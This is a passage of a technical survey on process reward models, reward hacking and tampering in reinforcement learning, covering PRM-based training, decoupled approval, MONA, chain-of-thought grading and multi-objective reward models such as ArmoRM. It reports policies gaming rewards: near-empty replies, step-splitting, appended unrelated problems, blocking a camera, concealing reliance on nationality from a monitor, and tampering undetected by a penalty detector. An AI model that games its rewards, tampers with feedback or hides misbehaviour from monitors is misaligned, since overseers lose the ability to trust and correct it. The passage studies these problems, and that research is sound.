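| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | Hacked after several hundred updates | No hacking in 532 updates |
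| Qwen2.5, 7B | Hacked at about update 30 | Hacked at about update 100 |

Policies that gamed the human-labelled PRM wrote empty or nearly empty replies, while the policy that gamed the unsupervised PRM wrote a single sensible step and stopped. For example, when asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, it correctly split the equation into two cases but solved neither, and the PRM gave it a score of 0.99.

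To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM by the ordinary supervised method, but on labels from the unsupervised PRM. The empty replies disappeared, and the policy instead put its complete solution into one long step, which is still hacking but does answer the question. The difference therefore seems to come from the labels rather than the training method, though nobody has yet identified why the human labels lead to empty replies getting high rewards.

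The unsupervised PRM averages about 48 on ProcessBench, which tests error detection, well below the 57.5 of the PRM that PURE used. Yet the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on it averaged 47.3% over three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% for training on checked answers. Error-detection tests thus don't reliably predict how well a PRM will work as a reward. Best-of-N results had a similar limitation, since they didn't reliably predict error detection.

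These runs also weaken the case for PURE's main fix, which is to add checked answers on 10% of the problems. Doing so did not reliably delay hacking, and in one run with the smallest policy, hacking started earlier with the checked answers than without them. The PRMs in the two studies differed in size and training, and Gadetsky and colleagues tried only one weighting of the two rewards. A larger share of checked answers might have worked, but there is no good reason to treat 10% as safe.

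### When the PRM explains its marks

Cheng's group hoped that generative PRMs, which write critiques, would resist hacking better. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained one in *ScalePRM*. To make the training data, they had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model check each solution 16 times without an answer key, then labeled each step by majority vote. A 14-billion-parameter PRM learned from this data to write a critique, mark every step and judge the whole solution.

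A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on this PRM's verdicts averaged 47.4% over six mathematics benchmarks, versus 43.9% for a policy trained on checked answers. The PRM evaluated the steps, but the policy's only reward was a final verdict of 1 or 0 for the whole solution. The labels came from a larger, newer model than the policy, so some of the gain may reflect that model's knowledge.

Rahman and colleagues also tried several ways to use the step marks, and compared them on three of the benchmarks.

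| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checked answers | 38% |
| Verdict only | 41.1% |
| 60% verdict, 40% share of steps marked correct | Lowest of the four PRM-based rewards |
| 80% verdict advantage, 20% summed step advantages | 41.2% |
| Verdict advantage, only on steps whose marks agree with it | 44.0% |

The most successful method, *selective advantage*, uses the verdict on the answer to reward correct steps in good answers and penalize wrong steps in bad ones. All other steps get zero. This avoids penalizing sound steps in solutions that later fail, which was one of the original reasons for wanting step scores.

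Rewarding the share of correct steps worked badly because the policy could raise the share without fixing any errors. If one of five steps is wrong, the share is 80%. Splitting the four correct steps into nineteen smaller ones raises it to 95%, and with a weight of 0.4 the reward grows by 0.06. The policy learned to split steps this way. On one problem, its solution grew from 19 steps at update 80 to 39 at update 270, with simple additions spread over several steps. Selective advantage also led to ever longer solutions unless the researchers penalised the number of steps, since the PRM missed most errors in very long answers.

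The reward that added step advantages divided each step's score by the number of steps. The policy learned to do the opposite, putting its whole solution into one step so that the reward wasn't diluted. Both behaviours exploit the difficulty of defining a step, which DeepSeek had pointed out.

The policy hacked even the plain verdict. At first, it attempted the given problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM gave a perfect score based on the added problem, while accuracy on the given problems fell almost to zero. Requiring exactly one final answer, with nothing after it, stopped this. Written critiques therefore don't protect a PRM from hacking by themselves, and the successful runs depended on format rules that the researchers added after seeing the failures.

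### Keeping the reward model up to date

As a policy trains, it moves away from the answers its PRM learned from. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) measured the effect in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The PRM learned from completed games how likely each action was to lead to success. After 400 updates against a PRM trained on 10,000 games, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while the PRM's reward kept rising.

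Choudhury hoped that several PRMs trained on different parts of the data would give different scores once hacking began, but all their scores rose, so comparing them did not reveal the hacking. Retraining the PRM on games played by the latest policy worked better. Over three rounds, the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter agent on new tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. Each round needed thousands of new games with a clear result, which are easy to generate in a simulated kitchen.

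PRIME, the method that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, updates its reward model throughout training and needs no step labels. The reward model is itself a language model, and its reward for each token is

β × log(p_trained / p_reference)

Here p_trained is the probability that the reward model gives a token based on the preceding text, and p_reference is the probability from a fixed copy made before training. With β = 0.05, a token whose probability has doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 gets a reward of 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. A token that has become less likely gets a negative reward.

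The token rewards add up to a score for the whole answer. PRIME trains the reward model to make this score high for correct answers and low for wrong ones, and the token rewards are a by-product of that training. PRIME checks each new batch of the policy's answers for correctness and then uses it to update the reward model, so an exploit that produces wrong answers should soon lose its reward.

Cui and colleagues report that PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome feedback alone with 40% as many updates and ended 6.9% higher. Comparisons by other groups show a smaller advantage or none. In Cheng and colleagues' table, the PRIME model averages 48.9%, and two models trained only on checked answers average 48.0% and 48.3%. Rahman and colleagues list it at 43.6%, just below their own model trained on checked answers. The training data differed, so these figures don't settle which method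 is better. PRIME also can't replace a reliable answer check, because it depends on one for every update and spreads the result over the tokens.

### Letting the answer check decide first

Another repair uses the PRM only when every sampled answer is wrong, a case in which GRPO can learn nothing from the answer check. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all the answers in a group of eight will be wrong 66% of the time. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got no correct answers on 45.6% of MATH prompts. After one pass of GRPO training, the share was still 39.9%.

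VeriGate applies ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers. When every answer is wrong, it uses step scores from the PRM instead. It sums these scores into returns, then subtracts the mean return and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with rewards, but over all steps in all answers of the group. When every answer is right, VeriGate doesn't use the PRM, since the policy has already solved the problem. The PRM can therefore never rank a wrong answer above a right one in the same group.

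Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy on six benchmarks improved by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, with less hacking than when an aggregated PRM score replaced the answer check. They also prove that adding the same amount to every return, or multiplying every return by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. A habit that raises PRM scores equally everywhere would therefore not be reinforced.

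The proof covers less than it appears to, because VeriGate sums the step scores. If a stock phrase raises every step's score by 0.1, the return of the first step in a ten-step answer rises by 1.0 and that of the last step by only 0.1. The increases are unequal, so the advantages shift in favour of early steps and long answers. The same incentive caused training with summed scores to collapse in PURE's experiments. VeriGate limits the damage by restricting when the PRM is used, but the restriction weakens as problems get harder. On DAPO-MATH, a more difficult set, the smaller model had no correct answer on 82.9% of the prompts, so most of the training signal would come from the PRM. In the paper's own tests, the PRM was also least reliable there and gave low scores to many correct solutions.

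### Rewarding proofs and checking the grader

DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning itself in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model for writing mathematical proofs. Checking the final answer does little to verify a proof, because the problem usually states the conclusion. DeepSeek trained a verifier on proofs that experts had graded: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that is sound overall but has small errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier lists the faults it finds and then gives a grade, which is used as a reward for the model that writes the proofs.

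A verifier trained only to match the experts' grades could grade a bad proof correctly but invent the faults it lists. DeepSeek therefore trained a second grader, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the listed faults are real and justify the grade. Adding this judgment to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of its critiques, as scored by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed as accurate as before.

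The proof writer also has to assess its own work. About three quarters of its reward comes from the proof's grade and the rest from the quality of its self-assessment, so it gets more reward for reporting a gap than for hiding it. As the proofs improved and became harder to judge, DeepSeek ran many verifications of each new proof, checked the reported faults with the meta-verifier, and used the results to retrain the verifier. This takes a great deal of computation, which the R1 paper had given as a drawback of PRMs.

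With extensive computation at test time, the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. These results far exceed those of the small policies above, but they don't isolate the effect of checking the grader, because the model, data and computation also differed. The verifier also grades the proof as a whole, so it doesn't need to define a step or combine step scores. Its training relied on experts who broadly agree about what makes a proof rigorous, a much firmer standard than people's preferences between two open-ended answers.

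## Approving actions instead of results, and why some developers do not grade the reasoning text

DeepSeek's verifier grades proofs, and writing a proof changes nothing else. But an agent that sends messages or edits files can change the conditions under which a judge later scores it, and an assistant can manipulate its users into reporting more satisfaction. Researchers call this *tampering*, which means corrupting the source of feedback to get better feedback. Process supervision may remove the incentive to tamper. If a judge scores each action when the agent proposes it, and nothing that happens later affects the score, training doesn't reward the action for its later effects on the judge.

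The main experiments on this idea use simulated games, short programming tasks and invented loan applications. None of them measures people's preferences between open-ended answers.

### The case for judging in advance

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun, starts from systems that people trust before seeing any results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. An AI adviser on business decisions could learn either from profits, which favour whatever looks good in hindsight, or from a supervisor who uses AI tools to examine each proposal in advance. The second method works even where results arrive too late to learn from, as with forecasts over several decades. It also leaves no measured result to game, which Stuhlmüller and Byun describe as "safety by construction".

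That phrase is too strong, because the supervisor's opinion is also a measure that an agent can game. Uesato and colleagues make a narrower claim in the discussion of their 2022 study of word problems. They say that process feedback stops training from rewarding an agent for influencing its users' future preferences, though the agent could still influence them. The usual alternative is to penalise tampering whenever someone notices it, but a gradual shift in what users want may be impossible to measure.

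The argument holds only if later scores don't count towards earlier actions. Training on PRM scores usually breaks this condition, since a step's return includes later scores. An agent could then gain from an early action that makes the judge more lenient later.

### Decoupled approval

Scoring one action at a time still leaves a gap if the action takes effect before the score arrives, because the action might corrupt its own score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) closes this gap by separating the action the agent takes from the action the judge scores. In each situation, the policy draws two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and the judge scores the other, called the *query*, taking its long-term consequences into account. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to its score and ignores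 all future scores.

Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. The policy chooses each action half the time. The average scores are:

- **judging the action taken:** 1 for working, 10 for tampering
- **judging a separate query:** 1 + 5 = 6 for working, 0 + 5 = 5 for tampering

With a separate query, the agent tampers half the time regardless of which action the judge is scoring. Tampering therefore adds 5 to both actions' average scores, so working still leads by its true margin of 1.

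The general proof has the same structure. Let δ(k) be the judge's true approval of query k, c the amount that tampering adds, and ∇log π(k) the change to the policy's parameters that makes k more likely. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) × ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) × ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to one, so raising some lowers others by the same total. This makes the tampering term drop out. The two averages in that term can be separated only because the policy draws the query independently of the action taken and c is the same for every query.

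Uesato and colleagues consider the second condition too strong for many real situations. It fails when an action raises the judge's opinion of that specific action. For example, a sales pitch might convince the judge to welcome sales pitches.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D room where an agent collected apples. The simulation stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or carry. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. Some agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and others used policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

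| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

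The last row suggests that agents disturb the blocks by accident in about 6% of episodes. Most of the improvement came from judging single actions and ignoring the future, which cut tampering from 78% to 26% with Q-learning. Decoupling then cut it to 12%. Without decoupling, the approval agents tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for the blocks.

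Penalizing the agent for detected tampering failed to prevent tampering. The detector caught all tampering by an agent trained without the penalty, but the agent trained with it learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results depend on unusually good approval scores, which came from a network that had learned from the true rewards. The experiment doesn't show whether people could supply scores of that quality. Decoupling would also make people's task harder, because they would have to judge actions whose results they never see.

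### One step at a time, with a judge who looks ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar idea to language models. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training is short-sighted, or myopic, because it considers only the current step, while an overseer supplies the foresight. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action, such as writing a set of tests.
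2. The overseer, who may be a person or a model, forecasts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training reinforces the action according to this forecast and any immediate reward.

The two methods therefore maximise different quantities:

- **ordinary reinforcement learning:** reward now + expected sum of all later rewards
- **MONA:** reward now + overseer's forecast of the action's later value

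MONA lets the overseer judge the action the agent actually takes, unlike decoupled approval. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent obtains an undeserved reward by combining two or more steps, none of which is enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to set up later rewards, given their model of which events can influence which. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

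In their main comparisons, both methods received exactly the same feedback. The only difference was whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

The first experiment used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness and validity, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but easy tests and programs that passed them without solving the whole problem. The ordinarily trained model earned more training reward than the MONA model but did worse on held-out tests of good quality. The researchers had to prompt the model to act as a "bad programmer" at the start so that training had room to improve it, and they believe this affected what it learned.

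In the second test, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the applicant from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow 70% of the time. A monitor penalised references to nationality. It found almost nothing to penalise in the ordinarily trained model, yet that model's decisions were almost perfect, which is impossible without using nationality. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The MONA model scored about 70%, roughly the best possible without nationality, and the change did not affect its performance.

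The third test was a simple grid game that allowed longer sequences of moves. An agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the game ended when a camera detected the box going in. The agent could score with both boxes by first using one to block the camera. Agents trained one step at a time with an accurate forecast pushed in a single box, as intended, while those trained over longer horizons learned to block the camera. With a noisier forecast, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. The researchers could still find a horizon that gave good performance without hacking, but an overseer's poor forecasts push developers towards the longer horizons that make hacking possible.

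Ordinary training doesn't always produce such strategies. In a fourth environment, two bidding agents could have earned more by taking turns winning auctions at low prices. Under ordinary training, they tried ways of coordinating but settled into competitive bidding, as agents did under MONA.

MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected output for each test. Flattery is also a single-step hack. Ordinary preference training usually scores one answer to one prompt, so there are no later rewards for MONA to cut off, and it would not have prevented the overoptimisation that Gao's group measured. MONA helps with agents that act, see a response and act again.

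### Does the overseer understand enough?

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), Steven Byrnes assesses an earlier version of the same proposal. He agrees that it would stop training from gradually reinforcing an agent's attempts to gain power or influence, but he expects it to reduce performance greatly. He imagines that an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier about the tempering temperature of its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an overseer who hasn't followed the whole design can't tell it apart from a thousand similar proposals that would achieve nothing.

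Requests for information raise the same difficulty. If the AI proposes to buy a laser-safety standard for $225 to settle a doubt, the overseer can't check whether it really has that doubt. To judge such steps properly, the overseer might have to redo much of the project. Byrnes suspects that a very advanced system trained this way couldn't achieve anything significant. He allows that the method may not make the systems that existed when he wrote any less capable, and may even make them more capable, but he assumes that advanced AI will work rather differently from language models.

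One example in the replies below Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post introducing MONA is an overseer who wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table. The overseer can then approve going back and clicking the right link, so the agent would be inefficient, but not useless. According to the replies, overseers can see the history of the task, and one reply recommends also showing them the immediate effect of an action when the agent is using a computer. Overseers can also ask the agent to explain its proposal, although explanations give it another way to mislead them.

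The MONA paper adds that evaluating a plan is easier than devising one, so an agent can do better than its overseer could. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's forecast is the reward an expert would obtain by finishing the task from that point, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert. They also prove that if the overseer perfectly forecasts the reward from the best possible continuation, the agent finds the best policy. Neither proof addresses Byrnes's doubt that an overseer can forecast that well.

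MONA inherently gives up some performance. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Training with MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Ought had already conceded that, more generally, training a whole system towards one measure nearly always gives better results on that measure, and that this approach had prevailed in computer vision and language processing.

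However, the MONA model wrote better programs in the programming task despite earning less reward, because the reward was a flawed measure of program quality. The language-model experiments had only two steps, so they show little about how the loss in reward would grow over a long project. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought people could still monitor and correct. The generally rising violation counts in the 2026 agent benchmarks cast some doubt on that judgment, but they don't show that MONA would be the best response.

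Byrnes also warns that an agent may acquire long-term goals that no reward encouraged. The agent has to think about the future to predict an overseer's verdict, and this may lead it to care about the future. MONA removes one incentive from training but does not control what else the agent learns, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that it cannot guarantee an agent won't develop such goals.

### Approval that depends on results

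The easiest way to forecast the value of an action is to let a model continue from it and see what happens. *Math-Shepherd* produced its step labels this way, and Setlur's group used the same method for its progress scores. Farquhar and colleagues tried it in the loan task. A fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and they scored the summary by how well that decision turned out. The hacking returned, even though training still covered only one step. The model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the fixed copy's decisions.

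The source of the approval therefore matters as much as the short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest to ask whether the action would help the overseer finish the task themselves. In most cases they would ask a less restrictive question: how useful the action seems if the agent carries on. Prediction markets might give better forecasts but carry more risk, because traders could notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and raise the action's score without the overseer learning why. If the overseer waits for the real result and bases approval on it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

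This limits the practical value of Jia's theorem, because step rewards recovered from a corruptible outcome would bring back the incentive to corrupt it. Developers who want protection from tampering need independent judgments of the steps, even where outcomes contain enough information to train a capable policy.

To reduce flattery, other researchers have recommended showing judges a simulated outcome before they score an answer. Seeing the outcome can expose advice that only sounded good. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and handle single-step hacks by other means. The two recommendations conflict because a judge who sees results is harder to fool about one answer but gives an agent more to exploit over several steps.

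### Judging actions without grading the reasoning

In a mathematical solution, a written step is part of both the reasoning and the answer, so a PRM grades both at once. But an agent may write a chain of thought several pages long before sending one email, and an overseer can judge the email without reading the chain of thought. The version of process supervision that Byrnes discusses would let an AI think unobserved for five hours, as long as it could not affect the outside world during that time. Ought, however, wanted people to understand and supervise the reasoning steps as well.

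The main reason not to grade the chain of thought is that people may need it as evidence of what a model is doing. Research from 2025 found that training pressure on reasoning text can remove signs of misbehaviour without removing the misbehaviour, in which case harmless-looking reasoning would falsely reassure people. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

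Their loan experiment supports this warning less than it first appears to. In one run, they accidentally reversed the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out of the summary and used it in the decision. The reward for accurate decisions must have been enough to produce this hidden influence, so the experiment doesn't show that the monitor's penalty caused it.

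The apple-gathering experiment gives clearer evidence that training can defeat a good monitor, although its detector monitored behaviour rather than reasoning. Uesato and colleagues suggest using such a detector to decide whether to release a system, rather than to train it. It likewise makes sense for developers to read a chain of thought for warning signs without rewarding or penalising its contents.

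OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders have no access to the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. This rules out using a PRM to reward the steps in that text, which is the most direct way to train a reasoning model with Lightman's reward model. It also rules out a reward model that scores the chain of thought as a whole. DeepSeek also trained R1 without step scores, but for reasons other than keeping the reasoning text honest.

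A developer who follows OpenAI's rule can still use step scores in other ways. A PRM can grade the steps of a proof or solution that the model writes for the user, and an overseer can score an agent's actions. A PRM could also score several chains of thought to select the best answer, because selection doesn't change the policy. Training the policy on the selected examples afterwards would put optimization pressure on the chains of thought again.

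Training can still affect a model's chain of thought when graders don't see it. When an answer scores well, reinforcement learning normally makes the reasoning before it more likely too. If a model learns to hide a fault in its answers, it could also start leaving that fault out of its reasoning.

There is a serious case for grading the reasoning anyway. Uesato and colleagues point out that in teaching, an answer without an understandable explanation may confuse more than it explains. Process supervision favours steps that people understand, whereas training on results may favour methods that nobody can follow. When OpenAI announced Lightman's results in 2023, it presented human-endorsed reasoning as a safety benefit. On this view, a developer who leaves the chain of thought ungraded gives up one of the main aims of process supervision.

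Developers can partly meet this objection by grading the explanation that the user sees but not the chain of thought. The explanation may then be clear and correct without describing how the model reached its answer, but developers can check it against the ungraded text. That text will probably contain more mistakes than it would under good step supervision, as the trace errors on Uesato's word problems suggest.

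## Splitting one preference score into several qualities

A single preference score blends accuracy, tone, length and safety, even when it is used alongside step scores. Wang and colleagues call this compression in their survey of reward hacking. Answers that differ in ways people care about can receive the same score, and training then favours whichever is easiest to produce. Multi-objective reward models are the proposed remedy. Most tests of these models use open-ended answers, which people or other language models judge without an answer key.

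### When the score leaves something out

One reason to score more qualities is that optimisation can ruin whatever the score omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person who values all L attributes of a world and a system that optimises a proxy covering only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls.

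Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 5 and none can fall below 0. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement will raise both to about 7.1 and let the other two fall to 0. Its proxy score, the sum of revenue and engagement, rises from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

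The floor of 0 limits the damage here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that full optimisation drives utility down to any given level, however low, under two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

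The result holds for every continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it covers, whichever attributes the designer chose. Under some technical assumptions, the first condition holds if further gains in an attribute are worth less and less relative to the resources they use.

This is an argument for a complete list of attributes, which separate scores don't guarantee. A person's overall verdict may reflect qualities that nobody thought to list, such as kindness, so replacing it with five attribute scores could make the objective less complete. The theorem also assumes full optimisation, whereas preference training usually penalises drift and stops early. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, as one remedy, that the person regularly revise the proxy to keep it covering the attributes that currently matter most. Separate scores would make this easier by showing a developer which quality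 is falling.

### When judges use different criteria

A second problem arises even if the judges together care about everything that matters. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study *hidden context*, which is anything that influences a person's choice but that the reward model isn't given, such as the judge's income or the criterion the judge had in mind. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that people prefer it to the other answers.

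Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The first group might care most about accuracy and the second about brevity. The table gives the share of judges who prefer each answer to each of the others.

| Answer | Over A | Over B | Over C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B wins by 1.4 to 1.2, although most judges prefer A to B. The reason lies in how the Bradley–Terry model fits its scores. At the best fit, the wins it predicts for each answer add up to the wins that the answer actually had:

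Σ_b sigmoid(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

The left side is larger for answers with higher scores, so the answer with the most wins must get the highest score. In this example the fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58% of judges prefer B to A, but only 40% do. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

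B may be the better choice, since 40% of the judges put A last and nobody puts B last. But the developer never chose this rule, and its result depends on which other answers people happened to compare. Without C, A would have beaten B by 0.6 to 0.4.

Comparisons also don't show how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot for college applicants learns to leave out a grant for poor students because most of its users are well off and would rather read something else. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 units on average, but 80% of comparisons go against it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, whereas ordinary least-squares regression on numerical ratings can. When disagreement is only random noise that affects every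 answer alike, comparisons and ratings lead to the same ranking. Ratings help most where people disagree systematically, provided they use the scale in similar ways.

The researchers tested the effect using Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. In one half, judges chose the more helpful answer, and in the other, the less harmful one. The researchers used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

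| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, as one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, as a range of scores, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row is the researchers' own method. Their reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, and they rank answers by the first percentile, so an answer ranks low if some judges would strongly dislike it. This works even if nobody recorded which criterion each judge used. The researchers scored existing answers and did not train a policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the first-percentile score would remain reliable during training.

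### One judgment per rule

An early system recorded the criterion by asking raters about one rule at a time. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers questions using web searches. They wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". A rater received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and reported whether it had. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several replies.

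This data was used to train two kinds of reward model. One predicted which reply people would prefer. The other took a dialogue and the text of a rule as input and estimated the probability that the chatbot had broken the rule. Because the rule was part of the input, a single model could handle all 23 rules. The chatbot's training then used the preference score plus the average rule score.

Training on the preference score alone made people like the replies much more, but the chatbot also broke more rules. Adding the rule scores and hostile conversations gave the lowest rate of violations, and people still preferred the replies to those of the untrained model. When raters tried to make the finished chatbot break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

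The separate judgments also showed where training had failed. Sparrow did not improve on the rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions and insults. Glaese and colleagues suggest that this was because they had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters, and because web searches sometimes turned up pages that supported a bad reply. They also suggest that many preference raters had never worked with the rules, so they may have rewarded replies that broke them. A single score for harm would have improved and hidden these failures. However, comparing training with and without rule scores doesn't show that 23 narrow questions work better than one broad question about harm.

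### Rating every answer on several attributes

Later datasets contain ratings of general qualities instead of violations. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia had about 1,000 American annotators rate answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes. At least three people rated each answer. The final dataset has 21,362 answers, two for each of 10,681 prompts. The table shows how well annotators agreed, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, and how strongly each attribute correlates with helpfulness.

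| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Annotators agreed much less about coherence and complexity than about helpfulness, so asking narrower questions did not always produce more consistent labels. Nearly all the answers were coherent, which left little real variation for annotators to agree on. The final figures overstate how much people agree in general, because Nvidia kept only the three most similar sets of ratings for each answer and dropped prompts where the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. In total, it discarded about half of all annotations.

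The correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.943, so correctness accounts for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness and adds little as a separate score. Wang, Dong and colleagues think the two are correlated because accuracy decides which answer helps more once every answer is coherent. Raters might also have let a general impression influence both ratings, which would produce the same correlation. The verbosity rating is more useful because it is almost unrelated to helpfulness. A reward model that predicts verbosity and helpfulness separately can learn to recognise a long answer without treating length as a merit.

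UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset, uses GPT-4 to rate answers on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and to give an overall score. This makes the ratings cheap but passes on GPT-4's errors. Developers often convert such ratings back into comparisons. A pair of answers rated 1 and 5 then gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3, as Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*.

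### ArmoRM: nineteen ratings and a weight for each

To keep that information, Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters that predicts the ratings themselves. They built it in four stages:

1. They took a Llama 3 model that already worked as an ordinary single-score reward model, and froze it.
2. They added a layer that predicts ratings for 19 qualities, and fitted it by least squares to ratings from eight datasets.
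3. They corrected each predicted rating for length.
4. They trained a small network, called a gating network, to read the prompt and give each quality a weight. It learned from comparisons in ten datasets.

The final score of an answer to prompt x is

score = Σ_i g_i(x) × (r_i − λ_i × r_verbosity)

Here r_i is the predicted rating for quality i, and g_i(x) is its weight for prompt x. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Safety should get most of the weight when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and little when it asks a mathematics question. The weights depend only on the prompt, so an answer can't change them.

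Most of the 19 ratings rise with verbosity, and non-negative weights can't cancel this out. The correction subtracts λ_i times the verbosity rating from each rating i, with λ_i chosen so that the corrected rating has no rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. Suppose a short answer scores 0.8 for correctness, 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.2 for verbosity, while a padded one scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. If correctness and helpfulness each have a weight of 0.5, the padded answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. With λ set to 0.1 for correctness and 0.5 for helpfulness, the short answer wins by 0.64 to 0.51.

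The correction removes the correlation only on answers like those in UltraFeedback, and the policy may move away from such answers during training. It also penalises length when the user wanted detail. The gating network learns from ordinary comparisons, so if the judges used different criteria for the same kind of prompt, its weights will again combine their views by a rule nobody chose.

### Accuracy against single-score models

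RewardBench, a test from 2024, measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. It covers chat, safety and reasoning, so it includes some questions with checkable answers. The table compares ArmoRM with the single-score model it was built from.

| Category | Single-score model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Hard chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
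| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
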